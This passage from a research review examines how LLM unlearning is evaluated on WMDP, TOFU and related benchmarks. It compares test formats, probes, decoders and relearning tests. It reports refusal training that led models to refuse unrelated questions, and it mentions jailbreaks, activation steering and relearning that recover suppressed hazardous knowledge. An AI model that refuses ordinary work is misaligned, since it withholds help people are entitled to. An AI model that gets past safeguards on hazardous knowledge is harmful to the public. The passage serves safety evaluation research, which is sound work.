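The mismatch may explain why methods differ so much on this benchmark. Hu and colleagues' method, which lowers the probability of the most informative words in the forget set, reduced cybersecurity accuracy by only 3 to 5 points. RMU, which disrupts the model's handling of the whole topic, reduced it much more. Hu and colleagues argue that this is partly because RMU damages knowledge that the documents never contained. They have reason to favor this explanation, since their own method had a weak result, but it fits what circuit breaking did to the filtered biology model.

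If a model still answers test questions correctly after removal, whether the method failed depends on what the developer wanted to remove. A publisher that wants its articles out of a model has no complaint if the model learned the same facts elsewhere. But if the aim is to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, the source of the knowledge doesn't matter, and a method that removes only what the model learned from particular documents fails because the model can still help.

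### Harmless questions raise the floor

A benchmark of hazardous knowledge can also contain questions that aren't hazardous. Easley and Farquhar had a person rate 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and 20 turned out to test ordinary computing knowledge, such as which command changes the permissions of a file. A good unlearning method should leave the model able to answer these. If $h$ is the share of harmless questions and $a$ is the model's accuracy on them, a model that has lost only the hazardous knowledge should score

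$$\text{floor} = (1-h)\times\frac{1}{4} + h \times a.$$

Gemma 2 9B scored 58% on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning. Easley and Farquhar assume that it would do equally well on the harmless ones and guess on the other 108, which gives

$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} = \frac{27 + 11.6}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

The real floor is probably higher, because harmless questions tend to be easier. If the model got all 20 harmless questions right, the floor would be 47 out of 128, or 37%. The sample is also small, so the true share of harmless questions could easily be anywhere from 10% to 23%. The floor would then be between 28% and 42% under the same two assumptions about accuracy. Shortcuts would raise it further, since the formula assumes that a model without the hazardous knowledge can only guess on the hazardous questions.

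Easley and Farquhar's method lowered Gemma's accuracy to 37%, which they describe as optimal forgetting. But they had set training to stop once accuracy fell below 38%, so the score shows that the method can reach the target range, not that it removed all the hazardous knowledge. In the same comparison, RMU also ended inside the range, at about 34%. An overall score can't show which questions the model still gets right. A model at 37% might be answering every harmless question correctly and guessing the rest, as intended, or it might have lost some ordinary computing knowledge and kept some hazardous knowledge.

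## Do the test formats agree on the same model?

The formats mostly disagree. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored above chance on multiple choice but near chance with cloze scoring, though they had never learned most of the material. Six studies used several formats on models that had learned something and then unlearned it. The formats disagreed in all six, sometimes about which removal method worked better.

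### The same people in four formats

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tried to make Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B forget facts about 200 famous people, such as the novelist Stephen King. They then tested the models on those people in four formats: ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, and questions that the model had to answer character by character. The multiple-choice items tested the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the character-by-character items tested the same facts as the ordinary questions.

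For each item, they measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The table gives the percentage by which unlearning lowered that probability in Llama 3. The figures in brackets are for facts the model was meant to keep.

| Method | Questions | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% (8%) | 49% (21%) | 20% (8%) | 15% (4%) |
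| Negative preference optimization | 47% (6%) | 53% (21%) | 20% (7%) | 17% (5%) |
| Refusal training | 58% (48%) | 34% (29%) | 6% (5%) | 19% (14%) |
| Direct preference optimization | 49% (33%) | 27% (20%) | 4% (1%) | 12% (6%) |

The first two methods trained the model on running text about each person, and the other two trained it on questions. Direct preference optimization taught the model to prefer refusing over giving the right answer.

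Refusal training appeared to work best on ordinary questions, but it did almost nothing on multiple choice. Even the 58% is misleading, because the same training lowered the probability of answers the model was meant to keep by 48%. Most of the effect came from the model refusing questions in general, and Ye and colleagues saw it refuse questions about unrelated things.

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization cut the right answer's probability by about half when the model had to produce the answer, but by only a fifth when it had to pick a letter. Part of that gap arises because a model that guesses still picks the right letter some of the time. If the questions had four options, the probability could fall only from 71% to about 25%. Gradient ascent lowered it to 57%, which is 31% of the possible drop. That is still less than the 42% and 49% in the first two columns, so guessing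 doesn't explain the whole gap.

Ye and colleagues think this happens because these methods lower the probability of particular tokens. Training on text about Stephen King makes "1947" less probable near his name, but it doesn't teach the model anything about the letter A, which stands for 1947 in a multiple-choice question. The results for spelled-out answers support this explanation. The model has to recall the answer without seeing any options, but it writes the answer in smaller pieces than the ones the training penalized, and the probability fell by only 15–17%.

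Their own method edits one layer so that the name "Stephen King" makes the model retrieve what it knows about someone else, such as Donald Trump. It lowered the four probabilities by 71%, 60%, 25% and 29%, and the drop on the facts to be kept was never more than 8%. The results still differ between formats, though less than for refusal training.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) found a similar contrast between two recall formats, using facts from the Wikidata database. A version of direct preference optimization scored 0.63 for forgetting with questions and 0.39 with fill-in-the-blank sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model refused to answer 11% of the questions and to fill in 1% of the blanks. Negative preference optimization, which doesn't teach a refusal, scored 0.64 with questions and 0.57 with fill-in-the-blank sentences.

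### One question, three ways to score it

Even a single multiple-choice question doesn't have a single score. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare two common ways to work out which option a model has chosen:

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid p), \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid q).$$

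One test format gives the model a prompt $p$ that lists the options and takes the most probable letter as its answer. A second uses cloze scoring, adjusted for length, to score each option's text after the question $q$ alone. A third has the model write an answer and checks whether it is right.

A stricter version of the letter score requires the right letter to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other three letters. Suppose an unlearned model, given the Boardwalk question and its four options, assigns a probability of 70% to "I", as the start of "I don't know", 4% to B for Oasis, and 1% each to A, C and D. B is the most probable of the four letters, but "I" is far more probable than B, and if the model writes freely it will probably refuse. An evaluator could report that the model knows the answer or that it doesn't, depending on the scoring rule.

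Feng and colleagues compared three versions of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, one unlearned with RMU and one unlearned with negative preference optimization. They used the first 100 questions from each of WMDP's three subjects. They counted the questions for which a short enough addition to the prompt produced the right answer, rather than measuring plain accuracy.

Both unlearned models did slightly worse than the base model when the comparison covered only the four answer letters, and much worse when it covered the whole vocabulary. With written answers, RMU lowered the score in biology and cybersecurity, but negative preference optimization tended to raise it above the base model's.

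Unlearning could hardly have taught the model the answers, so the higher score is probably a side effect of the measure. Perhaps a model whose normal output has become unstable is easier to push towards any given text. If so, a written answer obtained this way is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it seems.

In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues gave the unlearned models further training, then scored them again on WMDP's biology questions. The models returned to about the base model's accuracy when scored by letter but fell short when scored by text, and the shortfall was clearest for negative preference optimization. One possible reason is that the extra training mainly restored the models' ability to use lettered options.

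Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a *cross-format leakage matrix*, a table of how much removed information a model still reveals in each format. They argue that a model hasn't truly unlearned something if it can still generate it in another format. The proposal is sensible, but the cells aren't directly comparable, because guessing scores much higher on multiple choice than on most written questions. Where a reference model exists, adding a row for it would fix this.

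### Broken writing can look like forgetting

Fan and colleagues tested twelve unlearning methods on the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B, using multiple-choice and open questions from WMDP. For the open questions, they included a few examples in the prompt to show the model how to reply, and scored the answers by entailment.

Negative preference optimization and RMU looked equally good on multiple choice, with 28% and 27% of answers right, but their scores on open questions differed markedly. When asked to write an answer to one question, both unlearned models produced nonsense. On the multiple-choice version, both chose the same wrong option, D, which looks like successful removal.

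A repeat with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, shows why a low score on open questions can be hard to interpret.

| Test after unlearning | Negative preference optimization | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, open answers (entailment) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
| GSM8K, written mathematics | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 14% | 45% |

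RMU seems to have removed slightly more by the first row and slightly less by the second, and Fan and colleagues call the two methods comparable. But the model unlearned with negative preference optimization solved none of the written mathematics problems, so it may have failed the open questions only because it could no longer write a proper answer. MMLU would not have revealed this damage, since its answers are also letters.

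The choice of format changes how well whole families of methods appear to perform. Methods that push the model's outputs away from the base model's generally had the lowest scores on removed knowledge in both formats. When Fan and colleagues considered both removal and what the model could still do, those methods ranked last, refusal methods ranked in the middle, and methods that disrupt the model's internal representations ranked first.

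Refusal methods do badly on multiple choice, which Fan and colleagues give as one reason researchers seldom use them. The results of refusal methods on open questions vary a lot. Direct preference optimization did best, and it kept the model's written mathematics and instruction-following close to the original level. Its advantage over the output-pushing methods was barely visible on MMLU.

### Fewer harmful replies, nearly the same test score

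The gap is even wider in Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*. The method is a form of gradient ascent on WMDP's cybersecurity passages, with a restriction meant to protect harmless uses of the same knowledge. Ronchetti records the model's activations on harmless questions from the same fields and finds the main directions in which they vary, the columns of a matrix $V$. The training then applies each weight change $\Delta W$ only after a projection:

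$$\Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top})\,h = 0 \quad \text{for any activation } h \text{ that lies along those directions.}$$

Ronchetti tested Qwen3.5-4B on 519 hazardous requests. The model complied with 17.9% of them before unlearning and 1.5% afterwards. In another comparison in the same study, on the same requests, compliance fell from 22.5% to 3.9%. On WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions, accuracy went from 49.3% to 48.0%, a difference of 26 questions, which is small enough to be noise.

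The result shows that a developer could report a large reduction in harmful replies from a model that does almost as well as before on a test of hazardous knowledge. It doesn't show that the model could recognize the same facts it refused to write, because the requests come from a different benchmark than the knowledge test and measure whether the model complies, not whether its reply is correct.

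Results from other models suggest that the training strengthened an existing tendency to refuse. SmolLM3-3B complied with nearly 99% of the hazardous requests before unlearning, and the method didn't lower that rate. According to Ronchetti, when the method makes technical text less probable, a model falls back on refusals if it already tends to refuse, and SmolLM3 hardly ever did. On a fourth model, Granite-4.2-3B, the WMDP score did fall, from 38% to 28%, but MMLU also fell, from 52% to 32%, so the WMDP drop could be due to general damage.

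Ronchetti also tried a version that edits the weights in one step, without training. On Qwen, compliance stayed near its starting level, at 18.7%, and the WMDP score was 48.2%. The two versions therefore scored almost the same on multiple choice but had very different effects on the model's replies.

### Recognition tests that disagree with each other

The disagreement between formats goes beyond the difference between producing an answer and choosing one. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried to remove findings of published papers from OLMo 3 7B, whose training data is public. One of these findings was that training a language model on English job titles improves its results in English and harms them in other languages. GPT-5 wrote eight questions about each finding, two in each of four formats.

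In all four formats, the model chooses between supplied answers. In true/false questions, it judges whether a statement is true. In assertion–reason questions, it judges whether two statements are true and whether one explains the other. The "fill-in-the-blank" questions give two possible endings in brackets, so they test recognition, unlike the fill-in-the-blank tests elsewhere in this literature.

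Paul and colleagues divided the questions into two sets about the same claims and unlearned one set. These are the error rates for computer science claims after unlearning with gradient difference.

| Format | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Claims from other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| Fill-in-the-blank with two choices | 39% | 17% | 9% |
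| Assertion–reason | 51% | 18% | 33% |
| True/false | 67% | 0% | 18% |

Depending on the test format, a developer could say that the model still got 85% of the removed claims right, or only 33%. Multiple choice had the lowest error rate on the unlearned questions for all three methods in this comparison, whichever set they used for unlearning.

The model got 67% of 101 true/false questions wrong, well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing if it had merely forgotten the claims. It must have learned to give the opposite answer to some questions. But it made no mistakes on the other true/false questions about the same claims, so it seems to still know them.

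A simpler explanation for the zero may be that the model had learned to answer "False". In the published example, one true/false question states the claim correctly and the other states it wrongly. The two sets contain equal numbers of true/false questions, which suggests that each set got one question from every pair. If the first set had mostly true statements and the second mostly false ones, a model that had learned to answer "False" would fail the first and pass the second without using any knowledge of the papers. The model can't have answered "False" to everything, since it got 82% of the true/false questions about other papers right, but even a partial bias would exaggerate the difference between the two sets' scores.

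Paul and colleagues suggest that multiple choice resists unlearning because it needs deeper understanding than true/false and assertion–reason questions, which are simpler. The number of possible replies may matter more. Training against "True" on many questions repeatedly pushes the model away from the same reply, whereas training against A on one question and C on the next gives no letter a consistent disadvantage. The model would then have to unlearn the link between each question and its answer. On assertion–reason questions, a third of the model's answers about claims it was meant to keep were also wrong, so much of its 51% probably reflects general damage to the model.

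A small test with 50 open questions also found an effect. The average log-probability of the target answers fell from −1.39 to −2.59 per token, equivalent to a typical token's probability falling from 25% to 7.5%. Paul and colleagues scored only these probabilities, not the model's written answers, so the test doesn't show how often the model would still have stated the claim.

### What the training penalized

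The next table compares results from different test formats on the same model. Percentages are shares of the base model's score, except in the gradient difference row, where they are shares of correct answers.

| Removal method | Study and model | More left | Less left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Ye and colleagues, Llama 3 | Spelled-out answers (85%) | Fill-in-the-blank (51%) |
| Gradient ascent | Ye and colleagues, Mistral | Multiple choice (97%) | Spelled-out answers (45%) |
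| Gradient ascent with protected directions | Ronchetti, Qwen3.5 | Multiple choice (97%) | Compliance with open requests (9%) |
| Gradient difference | Paul and colleagues, OLMo 3 | Multiple choice (85% right) | True/false (33% right) |
| Negative preference optimization | Ye and colleagues, Llama 3 | Spelled-out answers (83%) | Fill-in-the-blank (47%) |
| Negative preference optimization | Feng and colleagues, Zephyr | Written answers (above the base model) | Letter, over the whole vocabulary |
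| RMU | Feng and colleagues, Zephyr | Letter, among the four | Letter, over the whole vocabulary |
| Refusal training | Ye and colleagues, Llama 3 | Multiple choice (94%) | Questions (42%) |
| Refusal training | Ye and colleagues, Mistral | Spelled-out answers (103%) | Questions (67%) |

Much of the pattern follows from what each method trains the model to do. Refusal training penalizes answering a question in words, so scores fall on questions answered that way but hardly change when the answer is a letter. Gradient ascent on running text penalizes the words of the answer, so scores fall about equally on questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences, which both require those words, and less on formats that require other tokens.

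The same thing happens with abilities that nobody meant to change. Ye and colleagues found that the two refusal methods barely affected Llama 3's scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which are multiple-choice tests, but clearly lowered its score on TriviaQA, where the model answers in words.

The format used in unlearning may also affect how easily knowledge returns. Feng and colleagues compared a model that had unlearned multiple-choice questions with one that had unlearned running text. When trained further, each tended to recover from fewer examples if they were in the same format as its unlearning material. The two models also differed in unlearning method, so the evidence is only suggestive.

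RMU disturbs activations instead of penalizing any particular form of answer, so you'd expect performance to drop in every test format. Fan and colleagues' results fit this, since their model scored near chance on multiple choice and wrote nonsense when it had to produce its own answers. In Feng and colleagues' test, however, the model's ability to pick the right letter from four options held up fairly well, perhaps because the additions to the prompt weakened the disturbance.

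### Does recognition outlast recall?

If models always lost recall first, as Orhan's did when they continued training on other text, an evaluator could run a multiple-choice test and treat failure as proof that nothing was left. Ye and colleagues' results support this rule as long as you compare multiple choice with ordinary questions or fill-in-the-blank sentences. For both models and all four standard methods, multiple-choice scores fell by the smallest proportion of the three.

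The spelled-out answers break the rule, because they test recall but held up better than multiple choice in three of the eight combinations of model and method. The clearest case is refusal training on Mistral, where the probability of the right letter fell by 11% while that of the spelled-out answer rose by 3%. Allowing for the chance floor makes the fall in multiple choice larger, so this case remains an exception. In Feng and colleagues' study, written answers also improved after negative preference optimization while the letter scores fell, but this exception is less certain.

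Ronchetti's one-step edit separated the two tests in the opposite direction from the training method. In one setting on Gemma 3 4B, it lowered WMDP accuracy from 41% to 35% but raised compliance with hazardous requests from 31% to 42%. Compliance isn't recall, so this doesn't directly contradict the rule. But the edit seems to have weakened the model's refusals, and an evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice score would have thought the model had become safer.

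A model can also fail recognition tests for reasons unrelated to the facts being tested. Circuit breaking reduced a filtered model to chance on multiple choice, even though the model had little knowledge to remove. The rule also doesn't cover Paul and colleagues' results, in which four recognition tests gave error rates from 15% to 67%.

A better prediction is that a method will most affect tests that resemble its training, and that knowledge is most likely to show up in a format the training didn't touch. This fits most of the table, including the spelled-out answers on Llama 3. Mistral is an apparent exception, because gradient ascent and negative preference optimization cut its spelled-out answers by 55% and 80%, more than any other format, though neither method trained on spelled-out text. Most of that drop came from a general loss of the ability to spell out answers, since spelled-out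 answers about people the model was meant to remember also fell, by 42% and 72%.

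## What do internal probes and relearning tests add?

Unlearning can disturb a model's output so much that its scores fall in every test format, even if the knowledge is still in the weights. Evaluators can check for remaining knowledge by training an internal probe to read the answer from the model's activations. They can also run a *relearning test*, which trains the unlearned model a little more and checks whether it learns the missing knowledge more easily than new knowledge. But the training in either test may supply the answers that the test then finds.

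### Training and scoring a probe

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation at one layer by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. In *LUMOS*, Ye and colleagues paired each question with one right and one wrong answer, ran both versions through the model and recorded the activations at the last token. They then trained a separate probe for each layer to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

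A good score on the training questions would not show that the model still has the knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 activations per layer, and a probe with 4,000 weights can fit several hundred examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Ye and colleagues therefore chose the best layer on a second set of questions and took the final score from a third. Choosing the layer on the final questions would also inflate the score. If 32 probes guessed independently on 100 two-choice questions, the best would score about 60%.

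Their final score is the average probability that the probe gives to right answers. It doesn't account for the probability given to wrong answers, so a probe that rated every answer highly would score well.

For unlearning, the evaluator also needs probe results from the base model and a reference model. The base model shows whether the probe can find the answer in a model that learned it, and the reference model shows how well the probe does on a model that never did. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on the base model, 70% on the unlearned model and 65% on the reference model. Unlearning has then removed two thirds of the base model's advantage over the reference model, even though the 70% looks bad by itself.

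### Early probes gave opposite results

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the version of Llama 2 that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. They used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions, each with a right answer and either an easy or a hard wrong one, and trained one linear probe per layer on both the unlearned and the original model. They also tried a *contrastive probe*, which is trained without labels to find a pattern that gives the two possible answers to each question opposite truth values. They used the labels only afterward, to decide which side of the pattern meant "true".

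The linear probes were about as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions, and slightly less accurate for hard ones. In all these cases they were more accurate than the original model's own answers. The contrastive probes were also about equally accurate on both models for easy questions, but their accuracy on the unlearned model varied a lot between layers, and on hard questions they barely matched the models' own answers.

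Lynch and colleagues conclude that the unlearned model still represents the knowledge much as the original does. That's plausible, because the unlearned model answered the trivia questions nearly as well as the original when asked directly. But without a comparison to a model never trained on text about Harry Potter, it's unclear how well a probe could score just from how believable each answer sounds. The small gap on the hard questions may be more informative than the tie on the easy ones, because ruling out the wrong answers to hard questions takes more knowledge of the books.

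Li and colleagues got the opposite result for RMU. They trained a linear probe to pick the right one of four options on half of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. The probe did only slightly better than chance at every layer, in models with 7 and 34 billion parameters. They took this as evidence that RMU did more than hide the knowledge superficially.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, argue that a probe could fail at every layer even though the weights still store the fact. They point out that jailbreaks still work on RMU models, and that a probe can only detect what reaches the activations. RMU scrambles the activations partway through the model, so earlier layers may not have computed the answer yet, and later layers may be unable to compute it.

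### A decoder that writes the whole answer

The probe might also fail because it is too simple. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), which recovered the year of Paul O'Grady's stag party, Reisizadeh and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a decoder that writes an answer word by word from one layer's activations. They trained it on 80% of the removed material and tested it on the other 20%.

| Removed material | Model | Unlearning methods | What the decoder had to write |
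|---|---|---|---|
| 20 invented authors (TOFU) | Llama 3.2 1B | Negative preference optimization, a simplified version of it (SimNPO), RMU | Answers to questions |
| BBC news (MUSE) | Llama 2 7B | Gradient difference, negative preference optimization, SimNPO, two methods built to be more robust | The rest of an article, or answers to questions |
| Biology questions (WMDP) | Zephyr 7B | Gradient difference, negative preference optimization, SimNPO, RMU | Answers, with no options shown |

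On TOFU, the decoders answered more questions correctly than the models did for almost every method. On the news questions, decoders reading the last few layers beat the models' own answers for every method. Decoders at several layers also recovered wording from the removed articles.

On WMDP, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score, 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for negative preference optimization. Yet the decoder recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that a model can fail both a multiple-choice test and a linear probe while its activations still contain enough information for a decoder to write the answer.

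The strength of this evidence depends on what the decoder contributed. On TOFU, a random 80% split would put about 16 of each author's 20 questions in the decoder's training set, so the decoder would be tested on new questions about authors it had already seen. If it had learned that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, it could use that to answer another question about her novels. This is less of a problem for the news questions, but only 20 of the 100 were left for testing, so a score near 50% could easily be off by 20 points.

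In some cases, the model's own output is also easy to beat. On the news articles, three methods cut the word-overlap score from 56.3 in the base model to between 0.0 and 0.3. Ordinary news writing shares some words with almost any article, so a score of zero suggests that the model isn't writing ordinary news. A decoder that had learned to write fluently would score higher without knowing anything about the article. The same applies to WMDP, where negative preference optimization can leave a model writing gibberish. This explanation fits the RMU result less well, because the decoder did better on RMU than on other unlearned models, though RMU may have left more general biology knowledge intact.

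### Did the probe learn the answer itself?

Researchers who study grammar in language models met this problem years earlier. If a probe can label words as nouns and verbs, the information may come from the model's activations, or the probe may have learned the labels itself. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed testing the same probe on a *control task*, in which each word gets a random label that it keeps throughout. Since the language model can't know these labels, any success must come from the probe. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes it,

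$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}.$$

A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 90% is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as more complex ones but were more selective. In tests of unlearning, a linear probe may miss knowledge the model still has, as RMU's probe may have done, while a more powerful decoder may find it but could also have learned more of the answers by itself.

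*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best way to solve one is to memorize a label for each word, which isn't much like language. In a test of removed facts, memorizing helps only if the training and test questions have something in common. A decoder can't work out where Oasis played its first gig by memorizing the birthdays of unrelated people. Testing on unrelated facts therefore serves much of the purpose of a control task, but testing on new questions about the same invented authors doesn't.

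The control also has to account for any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict which ones would let the model answer correctly when transferred to a run without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes had a larger area under the ROC curve than their controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

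For factual questions, a probe might rely on the wording of the answer. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* A simple probe beat the model's own choice in 11 of 12 ordinary models, by up to 41 points. But a probe that saw only the answers kept 96% of the accuracy, so the simple probe was mostly detecting whether an answer sounded true. This is the same problem as a shortcut question, but in a test of the model's internals.

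When Armstrong and colleagues tested the 12 models on three benchmarks of general knowledge, however, the probe was less accurate than the best version of lettered multiple choice in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by 3 to 26 points. It beat cloze scoring in 34 of the 36, so anyone who compared the probe only with cloze scores would have concluded that the models knew more than they could express. The evidence on ordinary models is mixed, since *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap* found that probes did beat multiple-choice answers. Still, a gap between a probe and one output test isn't enough to show hidden knowledge.

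A reference model deals with several of these problems at once, because a probe can use the same shortcuts on it. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, compared activations with a reference model directly, without training a probe. They used small networks that classify rows of data, such as records of bank customers, which are cheap to retrain from scratch. For each record they measured how similar the activations were in the unlearned and reference models (the cosine similarity, $s$), then calculated

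$$M_2 = \text{mean}_{\text{forget set}}(s) - \text{median}_{\text{retain set}}(s).$$

An $M_2$ below zero means that the two models agree less about the removed records than about the kept ones. Four unlearning methods passed the usual output tests on average, but $M_2$ was significantly below zero in 10 of 12 combinations of method and forget-set size.

This result is fragile. Subtracting a median from a mean gives a negative number whenever a few records have unusually low similarity, even if the two sets have the same distribution. When Cosma and Finke used the mean for both sets in a simpler analysis, only 3 of the 12 results were significant, down from all 12, and five changed sign. Somewhat reassuringly, they also found that pairs of independently retrained models can reach the expected value of zero. A small difference in activations shows that unlearning left a trace, but it doesn't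 show that anyone could recover a removed record.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Even if the activations contain the answer, the model may not use it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes this distinction, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes *amnesic probing*, a causal test of whether the model uses the information. The researcher removes the information from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't using the information.

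Removing a fact to see whether the model's behavior changes doesn't work so well for unlearning, because the model stores a suppressed fact without using it. The removal might change nothing, even though the fact is what the evaluator is looking for. A more useful causal test checks whether changing the activations makes the model itself give the right answer.

In a study posted to an online forum in 2026, one researcher tested six versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each of which had unlearned WMDP's biology material by a different method. Changing the activations of the version unlearned with RMU raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 28% to 54%, compared with 73% for the base model. Random changes had no significant effect, and the MMLU score stayed the same. The researcher chose the change without using the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues did use them, and their change to activations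 also raised the scores of models that had never learned the material.

The researcher then read what the models wrote for some of the questions they now got right. The written reasoning supported the chosen answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for a version of RMU designed to withstand further training. In the other cases, the reasoning contradicted the answer, made no sense or gave no support. But even on questions these models had answered correctly all along, their reasoning supported the answer only 60–63% of the time, so unlearning caused much of the incoherence. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 30 answers, which would be too few to measure the gap precisely, but they do show that a model can recover the right letter without giving a usable explanation.

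### Relearning and savings

Relearning tests apply Ebbinghaus's idea of savings to models. A fair test must compare relearning with learning something similar but new, like Nelson's shuffled pairs. For a model, the closest equivalent is a reference model that goes through the same training.

Many relearning tests have no such comparison. Lynch and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model on sentences from the first three books and scored how much Harry Potter material its writing contained afterward. After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series by their estimate, it scored close to what the original model had scored without extra training. But a model never trained on Harry Potter would also learn a good deal from 8,000 sentences.

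Deeb and Roger raise this problem about relearning speed in general. Without a reliable baseline, nobody can say how fast relearning must be to count as evidence that the model still had the knowledge. Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone either, because some unlearning methods are designed to make further training less effective.

To measure relearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues briefly trained each unlearned news model on a small part of the forget set, then tested it on the forget set. The scores reflect how much the model's output overlaps with the original articles and with the right answers to questions about them.

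| Model | Article text, before | Article text, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

After relearning, two of the models reproduced the articles much better than the base model had. Relearning can't restore more than was there, so the training must have taught them something new. The simplest explanation is that they learned the text of the articles used in training. The question scores rose less, and none passed the base model's. Lee and colleagues' reference model scored about 33 on these questions, but it had no extra training, so it isn't clear how much of the rise to 50 is recovery.

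PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, penalizes the model whenever a decoder can read the removed material from its activations. It had the lowest scores after relearning, as you'd expect if decodable traces help a model relearn. Its advantage was smaller on the questions, and on TOFU it tied with negative preference optimization. PARS also made the TOFU material look far less familiar to the model than any other method did, so it may leave a different kind of trace.

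### When the test teaches the answer

Feng and colleagues call this problem *information injection*. They argue that many tests put new information into an unlearned model and then treat its success as evidence that the old information was still there. The problem can arise with prompts as well as with training. In one of their experiments, an addition to the prompt raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 53.9% when they scored the answer letters. With the same kind of addition, only 26.3% of the written answers were right. They conclude that the addition may have raised multiple-choice scores without revealing much knowledge.

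They suggest counting the information that a test could supply, in bits. The right answer to a four-option question takes two bits to specify. If someone can choose any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the choice carries

$$20 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 299 \text{ bits},$$

enough in principle to specify the answers to 149 questions. No ordinary model could decode such a message, so this is an upper limit and not an estimate of what actually happens. Training changes millions of numbers, which leaves far more room. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to set an *injection budget* and report it, though they admit that their ways of measuring injected information are rough.

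### Reteach some facts and test others

Deeb and Roger avoid most of the problem by never training on the facts they test. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had started in 1949 instead, the base model's weights would be slightly different, but after perfect unlearning nobody could tell from the weights which year was right. In symbols,

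$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ is the set of weights after unlearning, and $I$ is the information that one gives about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they approximate it with a test. They take a set of facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn them all. Then they reteach 628 of the facts and test the model on another 157. If unlearning had erased everything, the retaught facts shouldn't help with the rest. If it had only taught the model to hold facts back, reteaching some might undo the habit for all of them. (Something similar seemed to happen to Bjork and Bjork's students after they saw a few of the forgotten words again.)

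The score compares the unlearned model with a base model that gets the same extra training:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after reteaching}}{\text{accuracy of the base model after the same training}}.$$

With Llama 3 8B, all three methods tested (RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers) mostly hid facts from the model's original training instead of removing them. The recovery rate was at least 88% for each method on every such set of facts, which included the years of events, questions from MMLU and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed.

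The 88% recovery rate includes correct guesses. If the base model scored 80%, an unlearned model with that recovery rate would score about 70%, but one that guessed every answer would score 25%, a recovery rate of 31%. Shortcuts in WMDP's questions raise this minimum further. If a model without the knowledge could score 40% and the base model scored 60%, the recovery rate would be 67% even after complete erasure. The results for years are therefore more convincing than those for WMDP.

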